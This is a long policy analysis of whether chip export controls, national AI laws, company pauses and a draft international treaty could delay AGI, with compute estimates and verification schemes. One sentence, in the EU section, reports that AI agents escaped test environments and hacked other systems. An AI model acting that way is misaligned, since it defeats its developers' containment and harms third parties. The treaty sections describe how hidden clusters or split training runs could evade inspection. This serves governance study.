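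Even that output depended on foreign parts. In 2024 Huawei got about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the controls began. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM, and half of the total use slower memory. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* adds that China made its much-publicised 7-nanometre chips on ASML machines bought before the restrictions.

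Older machines also make large chips expensive. Defects fall at random across a wafer, and one can ruin a chip, so the share of chips that work is roughly

Y = e<sup>−dA</sup>

where d is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, only 12% of chips of 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect rate. Production is slow as well. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates that Tom's Hardware reported.

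The effect on Chinese AI models has been much smaller. Chinese developers have stayed about four to seven months behind the Americans on most measures. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, from China, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which did no better. Meta used 30.8 million hours of chip time on full H100s, while DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and its chief executive said that the company's real problem was the chip bans, rather than money.

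A large shortage of chips can produce a short delay because the frontier moves so fast. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/k as much of it is behind by

ln k / ln g

years. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, g is 15, and a sevenfold shortage costs about nine months. The true lag is a little shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers learn from American models and rent chips abroad. This is a crude estimate, since a country's total supply isn't the same as the size of its largest training run.

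If progress slowed and g fell to 3, the same shortage would cause a longer delay, of 1.8 years. The small lag measured so far therefore doesn't show that hardware is unimportant. It is also weak evidence on whether controls can postpone AGI, because the controls left American developers free to buy as many chips as they could afford.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

For years Chinese companies could use chips they weren't allowed to import by renting them in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has imposed licence requirements meant to stop Chinese companies from getting large amounts of computing power this way.

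One of the companies affected is Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. In July it was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train Kimi K4, a much larger model than its predecessor (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who say that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The article also reports that another developer, Z.AI, has missed its November target for a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because of better American safeguards against distillation. The new rule could push that release into 2027.

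If each Moonshot release brought the same improvement as before, doubling the time between releases would halve the company's rate of progress, and it would fall another six months behind each year. But longer gaps between releases may allow larger improvements. The forecast is also conditional, comes from anonymous sources, and was made when the rule was only days old. Chinese companies have found ways around earlier controls and may do so again.

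The rule also doesn't take any chips out of use. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in under a month, to $7.19 an hour. Some of the computing power denied to Chinese developers will presumably go to their American competitors.

### When China could make its own

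The controls will become much less effective if China learns to make advanced chips without foreign machines. TrendForce describes reports that a Chinese state-owned company has begun producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines in series, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares this with ASML's 130 a year. Some critical parts still come from Japan, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot, and chipmakers may need many months to test the machines before using them in production.

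Chinese EUV machines are further off. In early 2025 China completed a prototype, built partly from second-hand ASML components, that produces EUV light but hasn't made a working chip. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a light source that it says is 90% Chinese. It produces 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds, and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. He says China announced a DUV machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production (Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

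The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on ASML's history, using two methods. The first adds the 23 years that EUV took to the start of China's effort, which the project dates to either 2015 or 2021. The second matches China's 2025 prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production. The project treats DUV the same way.

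| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from the industry's history | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| AI Futures Project, from ASML's machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| UBS, reported by TrendForce | 2028–2031 | Not before 2036 |

The DUV forecasts differ partly because UBS, a Swiss bank, predicts when China could build DUV machines in volume, while the AI Futures Project predicts when factories could use Chinese machines to make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale.

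All the EUV forecasts rely on a single example, ASML, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches failed, such as using xenon instead of tin to generate the light. It has hired former ASML engineers, and people in the EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them. The latest round of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest. China's weaknesses are in the supply chain, where a delay in one component can hold up the whole machine. Chinese firms have barely started developing the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs, and they supply less than 1% of the coatings for older machines.

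AI itself could also speed up the work, by writing control software and replacing some physical experiments with simulations. The AI Futures Project considers this a large source of uncertainty. Controls that let AI progress continue could therefore contribute to their own failure. A forecast of the late 2030s for EUV seems reasonable, but I would not be very surprised by the early 2030s.

China doesn't need EUV to produce a lot of computing power. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, using processors made on older machines. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about as much as the whole world had in operation at the end of 2025. How much computing power China has compared with the United States matters in a race, but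 a halt depends on whether anyone has enough to build AGI.

### Why pressure on a rival creates a substitute

A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to help a domestic supplier improve. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chip manufacturer had ever dared to switch on a Chinese lithography machine in its factory. Without customers, the companies making these machines couldn't learn from mistakes in real production.

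Export controls gave Chinese makers of chips and chipmaking equipment customers. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion lithography machine since 2025. The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers until the United States restricted sales to it in 2022, and it is now moving to factories that use mostly Chinese tools. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware, and Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026.

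China wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls. The state-backed lithography company SMEE dates from 2002, and a national plan made EUV a goal in 2015. The controls made success more valuable to China and failure more dangerous. They may still be worthwhile for the United States if delaying China by some years matters more than eventually facing a stronger competitor.

China's incentives would be different if all the producing countries, including China, limited AI chips for everyone, including themselves. China wouldn't be falling behind anyone, and it could keep buying foreign machines to make chips for phones and cars. It would therefore have less reason to build an expensive EUV industry of its own.

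A government might still want a substitute in case the agreement collapsed, and a secret AI project would be worth more if everyone else had stopped. The producers would also have to give up an enormous amount of income, and the United States would have to give up its lead. So far governments have used the chokepoint only against rivals, so the record of export controls can't show how well it would work as a shared limit.

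### The chips already installed

Existing chips would keep running if production of new ones stopped. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were operating. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would more than double the total sold. Google's chips add to that total, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google shipped about two million H100-equivalents between July and September alone. The total sold by the end of 2026 is therefore likely to exceed 45 million.

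A small part of this stock is enough for a very large training run. One per cent would be 450,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the low precision that leading laboratories now use. At 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

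The stock would shrink as chips wore out. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years, though its *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figure is controversial. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, so they would probably keep their chips longer if they couldn't buy newer ones.

Suppose that chips fail at a constant rate and last L years on average, while better methods multiply what each chip can achieve by a factor of a each year. After t years, the effective compute of the stock is its starting value multiplied by

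a<sup>t</sup> × e<sup>−t/L</sup>.

If chips last five years on average and no new ones are made, effective compute keeps growing as long as methods improve by more than about 22% a year. If methods became twice as efficient each year, only 14% of the chips would still work after ten years, but they could do about 140 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. If methods improved by 10% a year, effective compute would fall by about two-thirds over the same period. Research would probably slow down without new chips for experiments, but improvement would have to slow a great deal before wear and tear alone stopped effective compute from growing.

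A halt would therefore have to control how people use the installed chips, and inspectors would have to count those chips as well as watch the factories. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most of it would be easy to find. The rest would be harder to find, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that developers could spread a forbidden training run across many small sites.

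### How long the chokepoint could hold

If the United States and its allies keep using their control of the chip supply against China alone, they can probably leave it well short of chips until at least 2030, and short of the most advanced ones until the late 2030s. That might delay Chinese developers by a year or two. It wouldn't delay AGI by much, if at all, because the leading developers would continue their work.

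If countries used the chokepoint jointly, it could last much longer. A country with no advanced chip industry would have to reproduce ASML's machines and the factories that use them, probably in secret and without help from ASML's suppliers. ASML took more than two decades, even with the best suppliers in the world. A newcomer could learn from its example and might get help from AI, but ten years would still be fast. China is much closer and already has machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, so the limit wouldn't hold unless China took part.

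Control of the chip supply could hold AGI back only while AGI needed more computing power than a violator could collect. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would make up for a 25-fold shortage of chips in about three years. If they became 20% more efficient each year, it would take nearly 18. Controls could plausibly postpone AGI for a decade or more if China took part, inspectors controlled the chips already installed, and progress in methods slowed sharply. Without that slowdown, the delay might be only a few years, however well governments guarded the chip factories.

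## How far national laws and company commitments could hold AGI back

A government can restrict the AI companies on its territory without a treaty, and a company can slow down on its own. The United States, the European Union and Anthropic all tried some form of restraint in 2026. Most of their measures concern the release of models or the safety of models on sale. They leave a serious gap if the aim is to hold back AGI, because a company's researchers can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

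### American controls on release

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Under the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials secretly test how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing of development or release.

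Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company argued that it had to switch the models off for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Meanwhile OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch 12 days later.

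Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can use the model. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but has refused to publish it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the technology policy think tank FAI, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

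Conner's description seems right for releases. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was hardly voluntary. But the system's legal basis is uncertain. Just before the June directive, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the government could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without authority from Congress. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government hasn't disclosed the directive's legal basis, so outsiders can't easily check it. Open-weight models are even harder to control. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate them.

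The two interventions held up releases for 19 days and 12 days. The one against Anthropic also affected development, since researchers without American citizenship couldn't use the company's best models in their work. If such a ban lasted for years, it would probably slow an American laboratory, because so many AI researchers are foreign. But it would not stop American citizens from training a stronger model on American chips.

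### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, August 2026).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold doesn't cap compute, so a company could use 100 times as much and still comply.

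The fines are large but affordable. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, about what Anthropic spent on computing every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Losing European customers would hurt more. Even so, a company that expected AGI to be worth trillions might accept the loss, or develop AGI without offering it in Europe.

The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law does not cover such testing. If they are right, the EU's rules would not apply to the first AGI while its developer was still testing it.

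### A law that would reach development

A national law could cover training itself, and Amodei proposed one on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Outside testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

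In principle this last power could stop AGI within a country, since an agency could refuse every training run that might produce it. Amodei doesn't want that and would use the power selectively, because he thinks developers who make the right choices can keep the risks very small.

Selective use would be difficult because an agency would have to judge the danger of a model that nobody had trained yet, while the company would have more data and more experts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, supports giving the government this power but expects disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland sees more promise in a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could enforce a cap without predicting what any particular model would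 do.

Amodei also wants to limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could lengthen over time.

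### Why a delay of six weeks may cost only days

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. More than 100 employees are also moving to safety and security work.

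In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models through later stages of training, and the postponed run will benefit from what they learn. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13% more out of the same chips.

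A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows how weeks can shrink to days. Suppose that a new model would make a company's research s times as fast as it is with the old one. If the company has to manage without the new model for W days, it loses

W × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. With a wait of 42 days and a new model that speeds up research by 6%, the loss is 2.4 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 21 days. The company would lose the full 42 days only if it could do no useful research without the new model.

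Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each successive model. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait adds 20 days of delay per generation, or 120 days over six generations. More detailed modelling gives similar totals. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, while Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

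| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60–90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The middle row is the closest to AGI. The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't make either more reliable, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The estimates for the longer wait are generous, because he assumed it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

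Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days far too little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be needed once AI is improving itself. Even if every day of waiting set the company back a full day, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days.

Amodei described the six-week postponement as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with the estimate of a two-to-three-day delay to AGI, because he was describing the effect on Anthropic's competitive position. A company that holds back alone can lose much of its lead without delaying AGI by more than a few days, since its rivals keep working. A company that could stay competitive after a six-week postponement might not be able to after a year-long one.

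### Whether the companies can be trusted to slow down

Sacks, who still advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. Established companies can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than newcomers can, so rules of this kind could protect them from competition. The rules could still help slow AGI, because fewer developers would be easier for a government to watch. The greater worry is that a captured agency would approve whatever its favoured companies wanted to train instead of using its power to block training.

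The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement, published on 18 November, that described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster. The organisers also pointed out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

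In defence, Amodei argues that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take an interest. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could set the same example from second place.

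The postponement, announced 12 days after the statement, is some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for caution. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment. The February reversal is a reason not to rely on such promises for long.

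### Delay without prevention

The AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay is far longer than any of Amodei's waiting periods would produce in the project's model. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so other countries would probably have to take part.

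A single country could still delay AGI by more than a few months if it stopped development outright. The United States is the obvious candidate because it controls the three leading companies and most of the world's AI computing power. Chinese developers might catch up in about half a year, but the delay could last years if they then had to make new discoveries themselves with much less computing power. An American company couldn't easily escape the law by moving abroad, since it would need new data centres there and the government could block the export of its chips.

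The same law would achieve almost nothing in a country with no leading developer. Even an American law would prevent AGI only if no other country could ever build it, which is hard to believe when Chinese models are a few months behind. National rules can therefore delay AGI, perhaps for a long time, but a country acting alone cannot prevent it.

It is less convincing as an argument against having such rules. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Countries would also have to carry out any international agreement through their own laws. A government that already had inspectors inside its AI companies and the power to block a training run could offer a rival commitments it was able to keep.

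## How an international ban on AGI would work

Rival governments that wanted to stop AGI together would have to agree on limits and be able to check that the others were complying. The most detailed plan for this is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Its stated target is superintelligence, but in practice it would also ban AGI. It would halt progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

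The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has no end date, but countries would lift the restrictions once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong protection against misuse. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, and that a five-year pause might be too short. Yet their conclusion refers to superintelligence "when eventually developed". In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a similar statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Both proposals would postpone the technology indefinitely, and someone could support either while thinking that AGI will eventually be developed.

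### Who would run it

The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join the treaty, and some might later get seats on the council.

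No halt could work without the two leading AI powers, and two governments can usually agree faster than 190. But a quarrel between them, even about something unrelated such as trade, could paralyse the whole system.

Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear technology. Taiwan doesn't belong to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a separate agreement.

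### The limits on training

The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no approval, and the technical body could exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

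A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Without it, a developer could take a powerful open-weight model and keep improving it. Under the limit, people could still use the models they already had.

The main limit is far below what leading developers now use.

| Model or benchmark | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
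| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 |
| 100,000 chips at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days | 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 860 |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how large a training run it takes to produce a dangerous model. They would rather limit what models can do, but developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A low limit also leaves some margin in case training methods improve.

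In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 1,000 times the limit in the draft treaty. He would also cap the speed of running a model at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of systems that combined all three would be strictly liable for any harm, while systems with only one or two would face lighter rules. He wants people to develop AI as a tool instead of building AGI, at least until they know how to control anything stronger.

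Aguirre's cap would have been easier to accept in early 2025, because it would have allowed every model then known to exist. It would now restrict leading developers, because OpenAI's training run for Astra, on more than 100,000 chips, may already have exceeded 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A lower cap would give more protection, but companies would have to stop some of the training they already do. If methods became three times as efficient every year, those gains would make up the difference between the two caps in a little over six years.

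### Finding the chips

A limit on training is useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. Under the draft treaty, owners would have to place any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Countries would have 120 days to locate and register their clusters.

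Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken.

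Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and gives their estimates of how easily governments could find them.

| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
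|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably feasible | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

Someone with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the treaty's limit in less than two weeks. But with today's methods and chips, they would need decades to match a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The treaty could still work despite some undetected cheating, as long as AGI needed far more compute than small hidden clusters could supply.

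Very large data centres are easy to find because they use a lot of land and electricity. Intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are. To find smaller ones, governments could check sales records, interview the technicians who build them, and legally require owners to report their chips. These methods wouldn't work against a government hiding its own project, so other countries would also need spies, satellites and informants.

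To stop developers from splitting a training run among many small sites, the treaty would count chips as one cluster if they worked together over a network. It would also ban research into training methods designed for scattered hardware. Developers might still split runs without being detected.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the owner is training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a company serve its customers but make large training runs impractical. They could also install cameras, measure power use, or repeat some of the declared work to check the reported results. If they still couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to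 switch the chips off.

Chips that could report on their own use would make monitoring less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that a competent government couldn't secretly defeat. They saw little progress in the following year, so a treaty that started soon would rely on people monitoring the sites in person.

Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to inspect because every government would be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into them. The treaty would allow less physical access to these sites and more automated checks. That might make it acceptable to military leaders, but it would also make these sites the obvious place to cheat.

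### Policing research

The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods would otherwise undo the limits on compute. The ban would cover work on better AI chips too, because efficient chips are easier to hide. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs.

Ideas are much harder to detect than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the treaty's lead author, examines this problem. It cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, which found that developers had needed less computing power than eight H100s provide to work out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The treaty would let anyone own twice that much computing power without monitoring.

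But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers need more chips to find out which are worth using. Inspectors could exploit this by reading the code of every training run on monitored hardware. If a secret group discovered a better method on a few chips and then tried to use it on a large legal cluster, inspectors would see that the method wasn't on the approved list and could ask where it came from. To avoid this, the group would have to use the method only in whatever secret data centres it had.

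Enforcers would have fairly few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. He expects effort on frontier research to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level once it is illegal, because most researchers and investors obey the law, but he calls this estimate speculative. It also doesn't cover how much the people who continued could achieve, especially if they were the most determined in the field.

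Scher lists 28 ways of enforcing the restrictions, including interviews, sting operations, auditors inside AI companies, and AI systems that check the companies' code. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for uncovering secret projects. Governments could offer informants money, anonymity, and asylum for their families. An American programme that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

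A rough calculation shows why informants would be more useful against large projects than small ones. If each of n people has a chance p of exposing a project in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

(1 − p)<sup>nt</sup>.

If each person on a secret project independently has a 1% chance per year of informing on it, a project with 100 people has about a 5% chance of staying secret for three years, and one with ten people has about a 74% chance. The true figures would depend on how a government chose and treated its staff, but an informant is much less likely to expose a small team.

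AI could make such teams smaller still. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a secret project might need only chips and a handful of trusted staff. Governments would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. They could scan the work that models do on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every chip. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, and thinks the problem is most serious if AI can do research before the treaty begins, as it already can to some extent.

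### Whether governments would agree

The most obvious objection is that governments don't want such a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development, but they think leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk.

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for discussing serious AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name makes them seem closer to agreement than they are, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. It wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the countries would share testing methods but keep competing, according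 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

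None of these agreements limits training, but Scher and colleagues recommend a hotline between the two governments as one preparatory step. They expect a treaty to develop in stages, starting with measures that build trust. The talks are slight evidence that those early stages are attainable, but little evidence of whether either country would accept the later ones.

Diplomacy can also be slow. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two more years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. If talks on an AGI ban began in 2026 and moved at the same speed, drafting would start around 2039.

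An AGI treaty could move faster than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, because two countries could negotiate the core of it before inviting the rest. But it would need the full support of the United States, which was among the governments that resisted binding rules on those weapons. Much also depends on how much governments fear AGI. Most of those in Geneva didn't think delay threatened their own survival, and leaders who believed that delaying an AGI treaty threatened theirs would have a strong reason to hurry.

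Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the DealBook Summit in New York that politicians in Washington could now openly discuss pausing AI, because the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about it. He called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to existing models and developing narrow ones, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This would be a much smaller step than the draft treaty, so legislators might accept it more easily. But it would not delay AGI for long without China's agreement.

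### Countries that refuse or cheat

The treaty would deny AI chips and the machines for making them to countries that refused to join, while members could keep using chips under supervision. This would give a country without its own chip industry a good reason to join. If it refused and tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and deny visas.

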